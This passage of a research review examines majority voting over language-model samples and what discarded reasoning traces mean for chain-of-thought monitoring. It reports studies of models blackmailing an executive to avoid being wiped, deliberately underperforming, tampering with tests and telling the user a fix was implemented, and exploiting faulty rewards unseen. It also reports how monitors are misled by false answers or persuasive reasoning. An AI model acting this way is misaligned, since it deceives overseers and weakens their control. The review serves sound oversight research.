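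Voting can raise average accuracy while lowering accuracy on most questions, because the gains can be larger than the losses. Suppose a model picks the right option in 30 per cent of its runs and one wrong option in 45 per cent. A 64-sample vote is then right only about 8 per cent of the time, because the wrong option nearly always leads. If the two shares are swapped, voting raises accuracy from 45 to about 92 per cent. Voting can't lower accuracy on a question by as much as 50 points, because it only does harm when a wrong option is ahead, and then fewer than half of the runs are correct. It can raise accuracy by more than 50 points on a question where the right option leads narrowly. Bahuguna's results fit this pattern. The largest losses were 47 points for Qwen and 46 for Llama, and the largest gains were 66 and 70.

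This test is close to a worst case for majority voting. The benchmark's writers designed the wrong options to be plausible, both models are small non-reasoning models, and Llama's single-sample accuracy was barely above the 25 per cent expected from guessing. Voting does almost no harm when a model usually gets a question right. Althoubi tested eight models with eight samples per question and found that voting gave a wrong answer on at most 0.2 per cent of such questions in any setting.

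Majority voting does harm on questions where the right answer is in the minority, and the number of such questions depends on the model. Althoubi compared two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off. With reasoning off, an average of 37 per cent of questions had fewer than half of their samples right. With reasoning on, the average was 14 per cent. On those questions, the traces that agree with the returned answer are usually wrong, and any correct ones are among the minority traces.

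### Why wrong answers agree

Voting works best when mistakes are spread over many different answers. Althoubi measured this spread using 74,944 samples from the eight models on 1,171 problems from five benchmarks. The Qwen3 comparison is the most informative part because each model has the same parameters in both modes, so differences in training or size can't explain the result.

For a problem with $n$ wrong samples, of which $n_a$ gave the particular wrong answer $a$, Althoubi defines a collision index:

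$$C = \sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

The index is the probability that two wrong samples picked at random gave the same answer. If five of eight lorry traces were wrong, with three answering 13 and two answering 11, the index would be $(3 \cdot 2 + 2 \cdot 1)/(5 \cdot 4)$, or 0.4.

| Benchmark | 8B model, reasoning off | 8B model, reasoning on | 32B model, reasoning off | 32B model, reasoning on |
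|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

The index rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons. Some wrong answers to multiple-choice questions will inevitably match, but chance explains only part of the matches. Two wrong answers picked at random would match a third of the time on GPQA Diamond and a ninth of the time on MMLU-Pro.

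Reasoning might raise the index only because the model then gets the easier problems right, leaving errors on harder problems where it may be especially likely to repeat one wrong answer. To test this, Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. Reasoning still raised the index in all nine remaining comparisons. The tenth, AMC with the larger model, was excluded because it had only seven such problems. Its increase in the original comparison, the largest in the table, is therefore the least reliable.

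This concentration of errors did not make voting clearly less useful overall, because reasoning models were also mostly wrong on fewer questions. On such questions, voting still gave the right answer 9.8 per cent of the time for reasoning models and 14.4 per cent for the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

These figures give a rough check on the binomial model in the previous section, which assumed that all misbehaving traces reach the same answer. For mistaken traces, that assumption is fairly accurate on multiple-choice questions but very inaccurate on AIME, where answers can be any whole number up to 999. Cheating traces might agree more often than mistaken ones, since every run that copies from the same file gets the same number, but nobody seems to have measured this.

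There are two ways in which wrong answers could come to agree. Each question might have an attractive wrong answer that every run is separately likely to pick, or the samples might depend on each other in some further way. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, tried to separate the two. They took several batches of samples for the same question and used all but one batch to estimate how often the model picks each answer. They then simulated independent votes with those probabilities and compared the simulation with the batch they had left out. Their main measure is the ratio

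$$\phi = \frac{\text{average agreement in simulated batches with a wrong majority}}{\text{average agreement in real batches with a wrong majority}}$$

where agreement is the share of samples that gave the most common answer. A value of 1 means that separate draws from a fixed preference produce all the agreement in the real data.

For five open-weight models, with four batches of 32 samples per question, $\phi$ was close to 1 on both benchmarks. Their samples behaved like independent draws from a fixed distribution that favoured a wrong answer. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and its smaller versions, $\phi$ was between 0.81 and 0.93 on GPQA Diamond and between 0.59 and 0.78 on AIME, so a fixed preference did not explain all of the agreement. But the GPT-4.1 batches came from many people who had written their own prompts, and different prompts could easily have changed which answers the models preferred.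 Zhang and colleagues found that letting the preference vary between batches was more than enough to explain the gap, though they could not tell whether the models or the sampling procedure caused it.

The open-weight result supports treating runs on a single question as independent. It also means that extra samples, such as running the lorry question 330 times instead of 33, would give a better estimate of the model's most common answer but no new evidence that this answer is right.

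### Agreement as evidence of correctness

Users of these systems often take agreement among samples as a sign that an answer is reliable. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) is the largest direct test of this, with 265,000 samples from models in the GPT-4.1 family. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computing course drew 50 samples for each of their assigned questions from GPQA Diamond and AIME. Ding compared the share of samples that gave the majority answer with whether that answer was correct. The rank correlation, which is 0 for no relationship and 1 for a perfect one, was positive in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and benchmark, but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59.

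The full GPT-4.1 model had the highest agreement among its samples and the weakest correlation. On 77 per cent of its GPQA results, at least four fifths of the samples gave the same answer, and a system that automatically accepted those answers would be wrong 48 per cent of the time. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did better when asked to reason step by step, with 28 per cent of its high-agreement answers wrong.

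The data are limited because the participants wrote their own prompts and may have shared code, and nobody recorded which version of each model they used. Ding repeated part of the test with a known version, on 48 questions with 20 samples each. GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than the mini model's did (89 per cent against 82) and were no more accurate, although the difference in correlation was not significant. GPT-4.1 also dates from April 2025 and isn't a reasoning model, so the 48 per cent figure shouldn't be read as an estimate for current systems.

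Some of the agreement may have had little to do with the content of the answers. Althoubi recounts that Ding also shuffled the order of the options, and that the majority's accuracy fell from 50 to 29 per cent. A model that tends to choose option B will give matching answers across samples when the options stay in the same order.

Agreement is more useful on other tasks. In Althoubi's own data, a correct answer had more agreement than an incorrect one in 92 to 96 per cent of comparisons on MATH-500, and in 81 to 89 per cent on the other benchmarks combined. Guessing limits how well any such signal can work on hard multiple-choice questions, because a lucky guess looks the same as an answer the model knew. Althoubi estimates that about half of Gemma-3-12B's correct answers on GPQA Diamond were guesses.

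Bahuguna found almost no pattern on the same benchmark. The table shows how often the majority answer was correct at different levels of agreement.

| Share of samples behind the majority answer | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50% | 33.9% correct | 30.4% correct |
| 50 to 75% | 27.7% correct | 33.3% correct |
| 75 to 100% | 52.5% correct | 28.6% correct |

Bahuguna also tried using agreement to decide when to take a full vote. The system drew eight samples, accepted the majority answer if it reached 75 per cent, and otherwise took a full vote of 64. For Qwen this gave 36.8 per cent accuracy, against 36.9 per cent for always taking the full vote. It used about a third fewer samples but did not avoid the questions on which voting lowers accuracy.

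Errors that every sample repeats are the hardest to catch. Althoubi describes an experiment by Tan and colleagues, who drew fifteen samples per question and tested a detector based on variation in the samples' meaning. When the samples disagreed, the detector ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 88 per cent of the time. When all fifteen gave the same wrong answer, this fell to 46 per cent, slightly worse than chance. Comparing traces would not help an overseer in such cases, because there are no minority traces.

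A model's confidence in a single answer also doesn't help much in deciding which trace to believe. Bahuguna measured the probability that Qwen assigned to its chosen option when it answered. Even in samples that disagreed with the majority, the chosen option was typically at least 780 million times as likely as the next best. Bahuguna found no detectable difference in this measure between right and wrong samples on the same question. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of model, benchmark and confidence-weighted voting method, and none was significantly better than simply counting votes. An auditor therefore can't assume that a confident minority trace is right.

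### Two safety studies with opposite conclusions

*SafeLawBench* (Cao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) presents majority voting as a way to make models safer. The benchmark has 24,860 multiple-choice questions, mostly drawn from legal material from mainland China and Hong Kong, on subjects from national security to animal welfare. For each of 20 models, Cao and colleagues took five answers per question and returned the most common one. Average accuracy rose in 18 of the models and fell in one, Vicuna-13B, which was also the least accurate.

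The results were much less favourable in *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a clinical study in which a radiologist labelled every option in 200 multiple-choice questions by the harm that acting on it could do. A high-risk error is a wrong choice that could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or serious mismanagement of a patient. Eight models answered the questions once with greedy decoding and then by majority vote, mostly over 20 samples.

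| Information given to the model | Accuracy, single answer | Accuracy, vote | High-risk errors, single answer | High-risk errors, vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 79.3% | 80.0% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Question and retrieved articles | 80.8% | 81.2% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| Clinician's explanation with a distracting sentence | 94.5% | 94.6% | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Wind and colleagues concluded that repeated sampling is not, by itself, a major safety intervention.

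The two studies' results differ less than their conclusions. Voting raised GPT-4o's accuracy on SafeLawBench by 0.8 points and the clinical models' average accuracy by 0.7 points when they had only the question. On SafeLawBench's 24,860 questions, 0.8 points is about 200 extra correct answers. On the clinical study's 200 questions, 0.7 points is between one and two extra correct answers per model, well within the margin of error. Cao and colleagues counted the models that improved, which makes a small but widespread gain look impressive, whereas Wind and colleagues asked whether the gain was big enough to matter to patients.

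SafeLawBench's choice of baseline also made its gain from voting look larger. Cao and colleagues generated the five answers at a slightly higher temperature than each model's default and compared the vote with a single answer at that same temperature. By this comparison, voting raised Llama-3.1-70B's score by 2.4 points, to 76.6 per cent. The model had scored 75.2 per cent without voting at its default temperature, only 1.4 points lower, so some of the gain came from undoing the effect of the higher temperature.

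The more important difference for this topic is how the two studies define safety. On SafeLawBench it means answering a legal question correctly, and the results do not separate harmless mistakes from dangerous ones. The clinical study does separate them, and its dangerous mistakes were mostly ones that the models repeated across samples. Given only the question, the models chose a high-risk option by majority vote on 9.1 per cent of questions. On 6.9 per cent of questions they did so with a confidence score of at least 0.8, which measures how consistently the samples chose the same option. Nearly every sample therefore made the same mistake in about three quarters of the high-risk errors, so voting can't remove them.

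Better information had a much larger effect. When Wind and colleagues gave 34 models a short explanation that a clinician had written with the correct answer in mind, high-risk errors fell from 12.0 to 2.6 per cent. No real deployment could supply such explanations, but the result shows the models could avoid most of these errors.

Neither study tested whether a model would break a rule on purpose. If misbehaviour resembles the clinical errors, with a model doing the same bad thing on the same few questions nearly every time, voting will remove almost none of it. Voting would suppress misbehaviour that varies between samples, as the errors behind the SafeLawBench gains did.

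### Whether the minority holds usable information

Several studies measure how many correct answers majority voting discards. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), 15 models each answered 305 multiple-choice questions once. On 98.4 per cent of the questions, at least one model was right, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the 90.5 per cent scored by the best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average.

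Manrique and colleagues take the gap as a sign that the models collectively know the answer but voting fails to recover it. The 98.4 per cent figure is weak support for this, because each question had four options, and 15 independent random guesses would include at least one correct answer $1 - 0.75^{15} \approx 98.7$ per cent of the time. The models clearly were not guessing on most questions, but a lone correct answer among 15 could still be luck, and we cannot tell from the votes whether it was.

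The vote often fails to beat the best model, and this is firmer evidence. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) formed every possible group of three from 30 different models and tested them on MMLU-Pro questions. The vote was more accurate than the group's best member in only 9.98 per cent of the 4,060 groups, although a perfect selector would have beaten the best member in all of them. Among groups of similar ability, those whose members made more of the same errors gained less from voting. Different models should make more varied mistakes than repeated runs of a single model, so the results suggest that shared errors are hard to avoid.

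Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, tested majority voting over repeated samples from the same model on competition mathematics, where a lucky guess is unlikely. Three open reasoning models each answered 150 questions, with 16 samples per vote. The vote was right 78.4 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 samples in 43 per cent of cases (confidence interval 32 to 56). Even a perfect method of choosing among the samples would therefore have raised accuracy by only about nine points.

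Ma and Zhang then tested ways to overrule the vote. They obtained eight more answers and replaced the majority answer only if enough of the eight agreed on a different one. They call a change from wrong to right a rescue and a change from right to wrong a regression.

Drawing eight more samples from the same model changed very little. When the original vote was wrong and the rule required five matching answers, the new samples overturned it in only 4.5 per cent of cases. They confirmed the wrong answer in 31 per cent, and in most of the rest no answer reached five matches. This would be expected if the new samples have the same bias as the original ones.

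Running programs that the model wrote to calculate the answer worked better. Requiring five matching results produced 2.81 rescues and 0.67 regressions per 100 questions, while requiring six produced 2.59 rescues and no regressions. However, these results involve few questions. When all eight programs had to agree, they overruled the vote on only eight distinct questions.

A second model could also supply the further answers. A more accurate second model produced 9.04 rescues per 100 questions when five answers had to match, but no combination of the two models clearly did better than the more accurate model alone. A less accurate second model caused more regressions than rescues unless at least seven of its eight answers matched.

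None of these methods used the minority traces themselves. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tried to judge from the record of a debate when the minority was right. Three models from different companies (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) answered 1,754 questions separately and then debated them for two rounds. The debate ended two against one on 686 questions, and the minority was right on 175 of these (25.5 per cent).

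Always following the minority would correct 175 wrong answers and replace 511 correct ones with wrong ones, lowering overall accuracy from 74.3 to about 55 per cent. When the models disagreed, switching to the minority made the answer worse about three quarters of the time. The minority was right less than half the time on all six benchmarks, ranging from 14 per cent on WinoGrande, which tests what pronouns refer to, to 47 per cent on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge.

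GPT-4o, acting as a judge with access to the whole debate, also did more harm than good, correcting 70 answers and spoiling 94. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots that the judge shares with the debaters. Their own classifier, a set of decision trees, uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often other participants endorsed each side's reasoning and whether the minority kept its position. It corrected 39 answers and spoiled nine.

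The table gives both studies' results on the same scale. Because the studies used different questions and models, the figures show the balance of benefit and harm in each case but not which method is best.

| Rule for overruling the majority | Study | Answers corrected per 100 questions | Answers spoiled per 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the minority | He and colleagues | 10.0 | 29.1 |
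| GPT-4o judges the debate | He and colleagues | 4.0 | 5.4 |
| Classifier using debate features | He and colleagues | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| Five of eight programs agree | Ma and Zhang | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| Six of eight programs agree | Ma and Zhang | 2.6 | 0 |

The classifier's success shows that the discussion contained some information that a vote count missed, but it recovered only 39 of the 175 correct minority answers. Its net gain of 1.7 points is probably a little optimistic, because He and colleagues chose a separate decision threshold for each benchmark using the same predictions they then scored. With the best single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points. Several of the most useful features record how the models reacted to each other. Parallel samples never interact, so a classifier for parallel samples would have to rely on the content of the traces.

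An auditor would read minority traces for warning signs, not for their answers. The counts by He and colleagues show that the minority is a poor guide to the right answer, but they don't measure how often its reasoning contains a warning sign that the majority's lacks.

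## Experiments on what one reasoning trace leaves out

No published experiment appears to have measured how often warning signs occur only in discarded traces. An experimenter would need to sample many traces per question, aggregate them, and have a monitor read every one. They could then calculate the share of questions on which the monitor flagged a discarded trace but nothing that an overseer would normally see. The closest experiments either sample repeatedly and check only the outputs, or read the reasoning one trace at a time.

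*An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) is probably the closest experiment to this question. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get a model past its safety training. The study drew several responses to each prompt and counted the interaction as unsafe if any response was harmful, which is the any-flag rule applied to outputs. The measured success rate of jailbreaks rose with the number of samples, because some prompts produced harmful text only some of the time. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) found that testing each prompt with a single response misclassified 7.6 per cent of prompts. One output can therefore look safe when others from the same prompt would not. Neither result shows how often a harmless output comes with an alarming trace.

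Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues also tested this indirectly. In one of their nine tests of what a method can learn from a model's reasoning, the method must recognise reasoning that leads to an unusual answer for that question. A method's score is the share of positive cases it catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears, so random guessing gets 0.25. Most methods scored between 0.25 and 0.41 on this test, whether they used a language model to read the text or a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations. The signal is either subtle or almost absent. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short*, the conference paper on the same tests, reports that human reviewers were often no better than chance across the nine tasks. An auditor who has kept only one trace therefore probably can't tell from its text whether the other 32 would have agreed with it.

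### Cutting a trace and regenerating the rest

A model that produced one trace could have produced many others, and Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, argue that nobody can explain its behaviour from one alone. Their method starts from a finished trace and works as follows:

1. Choose a sentence, and delete it and everything after it.
2. Have the model continue from that point 100 times, and record how each continuation ends.
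3. Keep the continuations whose first new sentence differs in meaning from the deleted one.
4. Compare their outcomes with the outcomes when the original sentence stays in place.

If $P(a)$ is the share of continuations that end in outcome $a$ without the sentence and $Q(a)$ the share with it, the sentence's importance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence

$$D_{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_a P(a)\log\frac{P(a)}{Q(a)}$$

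which is zero when the two sets of outcomes match. For a choice between two outcomes that are about equally likely, a divergence of 0.003 means that the sentence shifts the odds by roughly four percentage points.

The simple version is flawed because, after a sentence is cut, the model may express the same idea a little later. Macar and colleagues therefore cut again wherever the idea returns, and they call the number of cuts after which it returns its resilience. Their refined measure of importance uses only continuations in which the idea never returns.

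Macar and colleagues applied this method to a well-known test scenario in which a model works as an email assistant at a consulting firm. The model reads that the company will wipe it at five o'clock, and that the executive in charge of the wipe is having an affair. They collected 20 traces that ended in blackmail from each of four open-weight reasoning models. Another model sorted the regenerated endings into six types, ranging from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

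Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", mattered very little. They disappeared after one to four cuts, fewer than any other kind of sentence, and their refined importance was 0.001 to 0.003. Inserting them into other traces also barely changed the blackmail rate. Sentences that set out a plan, such as an email threatening to reveal the affair, had more effect. So did some sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns, when the model had generated them itself at that point in the trace. In some cases these eliminated the blackmail entirely, while handwritten versions did little.

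Macar and colleagues call the self-preservation result a null finding and don't claim that it is conclusive. Their method analyzes only text, so a model could act on a motive that it never writes down. The emails announcing the wipe also stayed in the prompt throughout, so deleting a sentence about survival did not remove the threat the model was responding to.

The blackmail experiment shows that a motive can appear in a trace without doing much to produce the behaviour, so counting how often it appears, a common way of reading traces, can't establish the cause. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found self-preservation reasoning in 99.3 per cent of the samples in which models deliberately underperformed, and uses this as one of three arguments that the models were protecting themselves and not just following instructions. That may still be right,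 since the behaviour and the models were different from those in the blackmail experiment.

An alarming sentence in a discarded trace could help an auditor explain why the model misbehaved or predict that it will. The blackmail experiment is evidence against the first use, at least for statements about survival. It provides little evidence about the second, because all the original traces ended in blackmail, so we don't learn how often the same sentences occur in traces that end harmlessly. A sentence that doesn't cause misbehavior can still predict it well if the model writes it mostly in traces that end in misbehavior.

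Resampling could answer both questions for a particular trace. Suppose a discarded lorry trace contains the remark that nobody will check the total. The auditor could regenerate the rest of the trace 100 times with the remark and 100 times without it. If 20 continuations cheated in the first set and 19 in the second, the remark would explain almost none of the cheating, but a cheating rate of about 20 per cent would still be alarming. That rate would not be an estimate of $p$, though, because every continuation starts from the same opening, which may be unusual.

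The main obstacle is the amount of compute required. At 100 continuations per sentence, a trace of 200 sentences needs 20,000 continuations, and Macar and colleagues recommend the method for offline analysis, not live monitoring. Parallel sampling already produces some of these continuations, since 33 independent traces are 33 continuations from the beginning. But to test a particular sentence, an auditor needs continuations from later points, which parallel sampling doesn't produce.

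Where a sentence appears in a trace also matters. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared written reasoning with a proxy for when the model internally commits to an answer, across nine models and seven benchmarks. The two matched on 61.9 per cent of steps. In 58.0 per cent of the detected mismatches, the model had already settled on its answer but was still writing what looked like deliberation. An alarming passage near the end of a trace may therefore have had no influence on the answer.

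*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes a voting method that truncates every sample, regenerates the ending and gives more weight to samples that reach their original answer again. A minority answer therefore gains weight if regeneration often reproduces it. An answer copied from a file would presumably gain weight too, if the copying happened before the cut.

### Influences that no trace mentions

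Some influences on a model's answer leave no sign in any single trace that a monitor could flag. Macar and colleagues gave a small reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong option. They found 40 questions on which the hint raised the share of runs choosing that option by at least ten percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace in which the model chose the hinted option without mentioning the hint. They then copied the start of each trace into a prompt without the hint, adding one sentence at a time, and sampled 100 answers at each length.

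The more of the trace Macar and colleagues moved, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint seems to have affected many small decisions, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The word "Wait", for example, appeared 30 per cent less often in hinted traces. No single sentence contained the bias. Macar and colleagues call this nudged reasoning, and point out that a monitor looking for a single lie may not find one.

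Comparing many traces can reveal bias that reading them individually would miss. In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues had a model decide whether to interview job applicants whose CVs were identical except for the name, and collected 500 traces for each version. The traces almost never mentioned ethnicity or gender. But some kinds of sentence appeared more often for one group than another, and these tended to push the decision in the direction of the bias (a correlation of 0.25). These differences accounted for an average of 77.5 per cent of the gap in interview decisions between Black women and white men, although the statistical test was significant for only five of the eight CVs.

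This is a better reason to keep discarded traces than the hope that the model admits its bias in one of them. It also shows that sampling one prompt 33 times isn't enough, because the experimenters could see the bias only by comparing those traces with a second set, from a prompt that differed in the applicant's name.

Even when a task is hard enough that a model must write down its reasoning to reach the answer, that reasoning can leave out factors that affect the answer. Korbak and colleagues argued that monitoring should work best on such tasks. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) tested a difficult medical diagnosis task of this kind and found that the patient's sex strongly influenced the distribution of answers, yet the model almost never mentioned this in its reasoning.

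### What an answer-only monitor misses

A monitor that reads only the returned answer misses anything mentioned only in the reasoning traces. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* measured this loss for misleading hints. Twelve open-weight reasoning models answered 498 questions with hints of six kinds, including a professor's opinion and a leaked answer key. In 10,506 cases, the model chose the wrong option the hint suggested. A keyword search then checked the reasoning and the visible answer separately for any mention of the hint.

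| Where the model mentioned the hint | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and answer | 3,402 | 32.4% |
| Reasoning only | 5,820 | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 48 | 0.5% |
| Neither | 1,236 | 11.8% |

The 55.4 per cent is a share of all cases. Among the 9,222 in which the reasoning mentioned the hint, the answer left it out 63 per cent of the time. The share of cases with a mention only in the reasoning ranged from 19.6 per cent for Qwen3.5-27B to 94.7 per cent for Step-3.5-Flash. GPT-OSS-120B did not mention the hint in its answer in any of 819 cases. The share also varied by type of hint, from 38.7 per cent when models followed a professor to 62.7 per cent when they used information that they had been told was unauthorised.

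These figures are rough because they come from a search for keywords such as "pattern", "source" and "evaluation", which can easily appear in reasoning unrelated to the hint. Traces thousands of words long also have many more chances to contain a keyword than short answers do. The study also counts a model as influenced whenever it picks the hinted wrong option, though it would sometimes have picked that option anyway. The true gap could be smaller than the table shows, although it would take many accidental matches to explain 5,820 cases against 48.

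*Monitoring Monitorability*, a 2025 OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, deals with the second problem by running each question with and without the hint. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 85 per cent of the time when it sees the hint and 25 per cent of the time when it doesn't. The hint then accounts for at least 60 of the 85 points, so a good monitor should detect its influence in at least 60/85, or about 71 per cent, of the traces that end in the hinted answer. The calculation requires repeated sampling, because a single trace can't show whether the model would have given the same answer without the hint.

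Besides hints, the evaluations check whether a monitor can recognise which theorem a model used to solve a problem, or detect sabotage and cheating. One group of evaluations uses impossible programming tasks, so a model that passes a task's tests must have tampered with something. In each kind of evaluation, GPT-5 acted as the monitor and received the reasoning alone, the actions and final answer alone, or everything.

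Monitors that saw only actions and answers did rather poorly on the same score that Ivanova and colleagues used, where guessing gets 0.25. Monitors that saw only the reasoning did much better, and those that saw everything generally did best. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception, with relatively informative actions and answers but the least informative reasoning of the models compared.

In one trace from the impossible programming tasks, the model considered a trick with the system clock and remarked that it was "arguably cheating". In another, the model tampered with the tests and told the user that it had implemented the fix, and nothing in its reasoning suggested that it was doing anything wrong. If a system had sampled both and kept the second, the only written warning would have been in the discarded trace. These examples show that this can happen, but two are too few to estimate how often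 it does.

Guan and colleagues also found that a model is easier to monitor when it uses more computation to answer. They varied the model's reasoning effort, which controls how much it writes before answering, so the result is about longer traces. It may not hold for parallel sampling, which uses the computation to produce more traces. If a developer replaced one long trace with 33 short ones, each might well be harder to monitor than the original, but the monitor would have 33 chances to notice something. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is larger.

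Extra samples would not help if training had removed the evidence from all of them. Guan and colleagues found no material decline in monitorability over two large reinforcement-learning runs. But *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that models trained on a faulty reward learned to exploit the fault. Monitors often missed the exploitation because the reasoning looked as if the model were doing what its developers intended. Switching to a stronger monitor raised two versions of the monitorability score by only 0.09 and 0.12 on average.

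More text can also mislead a monitor. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts* (2025), monitors judged whether a model's answers complied with a set of written principles. In some cases, a small monitor correctly spotted a violation when it read only the answer, but judged the same answer compliant when it also read the reasoning, which contained a persuasive justification. Stronger monitors were sometimes misled too. A provider could guard against this by running one monitor on the answers and another on the traces, and reviewing any case where they disagree.

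### Right answers from invalid traces

A monitor can't safely trust a trace just because it reached the winning answer, and the synthetic arithmetic experiments by Puduppully and colleagues give some idea of how unsafe that is. Their program checks that each step uses the right inputs and calculates correctly, and that the trace ends at the requested quantity. They trained models of 124 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on valid traces for problems of up to 15 operations.

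Correct answers to problems like those in training nearly always had valid traces. Accuracy fell to 58.0 per cent on problems with 23 operations, and 31.6 per cent of the correct answers on the hardest problems had invalid traces. More than half of these invalid traces passed every grammar and arithmetic check and failed only because a step used the wrong quantity.

Luck explains part of this. The answers are whole numbers from 0 to 22, and zero is so common that a program that always answered zero would be right about 15 per cent of the time. But about 18 per cent of all problems at this level (31.6 per cent of 58.0) got a correct answer with an invalid trace, and roughly 60 per cent of the traces were invalid. So roughly 30 per cent of invalid traces reached the right answer, about twice the rate for always answering zero.

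A trace can help a model even when it makes no sense as an argument. Puduppully and colleagues trained another model on traces in which they had shuffled a tenth of the words in each sentence. It was about as accurate as the original, answering 60.1 per cent of 23-operation problems correctly, but none of its traces passed the checks. A model trained on traces from different problems still answered 82 per cent of familiar problems correctly, though most of those were short.

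If the same proportion held for the lorry question, about six of the nineteen traces that answered 12 would contain an invalid derivation. This is only an illustration, because the experiment used one trace per problem and no random sampling, and large commercial models may do much better or worse.

Minority traces can also contain sound reasoning. *Correct Chains, Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models on logic problems with unfamiliar names for the operators. On problems seven steps deep, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 31 wrong answers, all after reasoning in which every written step was correct. A vote would count each of these traces toward its wrong final answer, even though its reasoning supports the right one.

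### Telling the monitor which answer won

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* tested whether knowing the correct answer helps a monitor find mistakes in reasoning. Three leading models wrote 237 step-by-step solutions to 79 very hard physics questions. Physicists and language models then labelled the first false step, if any, in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. There were 130 solutions with the right answer and no errors, 83 with the wrong answer, and 24 with the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. Eight models acted as monitors, sometimes with the correct answer and sometimes without it.

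Having the correct answer appeared to raise average accuracy, with equal weight on catching errors and clearing sound solutions, from 63.7 to 79.6 per cent. But most of the improvement in catching errors came from solutions with a wrong final answer, which a monitor can flag without reading any of the steps. There was no sign of improvement on the 24 solutions with a right answer and a flawed argument.

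The experimenters then kept the solutions the same and lied to seven of the monitors about the correct answer.

| Solutions | What the monitor was told | Compared with | Change in share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | The correct answer | No answer | +30 points |
| Right answer, error in reasoning | The correct answer | No answer | −8 points (interval −20 to +3) |
| Wrong answer | That the solution's own wrong answer was correct | No answer | −39 points |
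| Right answer, no errors | That a different, wrong answer was correct | The correct answer | +58 points |

False answers misled even strong monitors. When told that a solution's wrong answer was correct, Claude Fable 5 flagged 19 per cent of the faulty solutions, down from 83 per cent. In 177 cases, a monitor had located the first error exactly without being given an answer. It then passed the same solution 55 per cent of the time when told that the wrong answer was right, compared with 1 per cent when told the truth. False answers also led monitors to report errors that did not exist. When a monitor newly flagged an error-free solution because of a false answer, it blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning 83 per cent of the time.

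A system that tells its monitor the winning answer risks both problems whenever the vote is wrong. Suppose the true minimum in the lorry example is 11. A monitor that takes 12 as correct would be too lenient with the nineteen wrong traces and would look for faults in the five right ones. Even if 12 is correct, the run that copied it from last week's solution would match the expected answer, and knowing the answer did not help monitors find errors in traces that matched it.

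The effect might be weaker in practice. The monitors were told that the false answers were known to be correct, and a vote count is less authoritative. When they received the true answer only as an unverified suggestion, their accuracy rose to 71.2 per cent, about halfway between the other two results, but they never received a false answer worded this way. The errors were ordinary mistakes, and only two of the 24 flawed arguments with right answers had a fault in the part that supported the conclusion. A monitor checking for cheating may also depend less on the final answer than one checking for physics errors.

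It is still sensible to have the monitor judge each trace before it sees the result. The monitor should probably also read the traces separately, since one that sees all 33 together can count the votes itself. The first judgement needs to stay on record too. In one version of the experiment, monitors gave a verdict and could revise it after seeing the correct answer. When revising, they flagged 94 per cent of the wrong-answer solutions they had passed, but only 18 per cent of the right-answer solutions whose errors they had missed. They also withdrew some correct flags.

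### Streams that stay readable

Some researchers have tried to build models whose parallel reasoning a monitor can read. In *Multi-Stream LLMs*, Su, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models to write several streams of text at once, adding one token to each at every step. Their larger model, based on Qwen3.5-27B, has ten streams: one for the user's input, one for the visible answer and eight for internal thinking, each with its own role. The streams can read each other's earlier tokens, so they form a single run rather than independent samples. No vote or selection takes place among them, and a monitor can read all eight thinking streams.

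To test whether this helps monitoring, Su and colleagues gave the models situations designed to provoke six types of covert misbehaviour. They then had a language model read the reasoning and try to identify the type.

| Model | Monitor accuracy, original model | Monitor accuracy, stream model |
|---|---|---|
| 8B | 30% (18 to 42) | 43% (22 to 65) |
| 27B | 26% (14 to 38) | 44% (30 to 58) |

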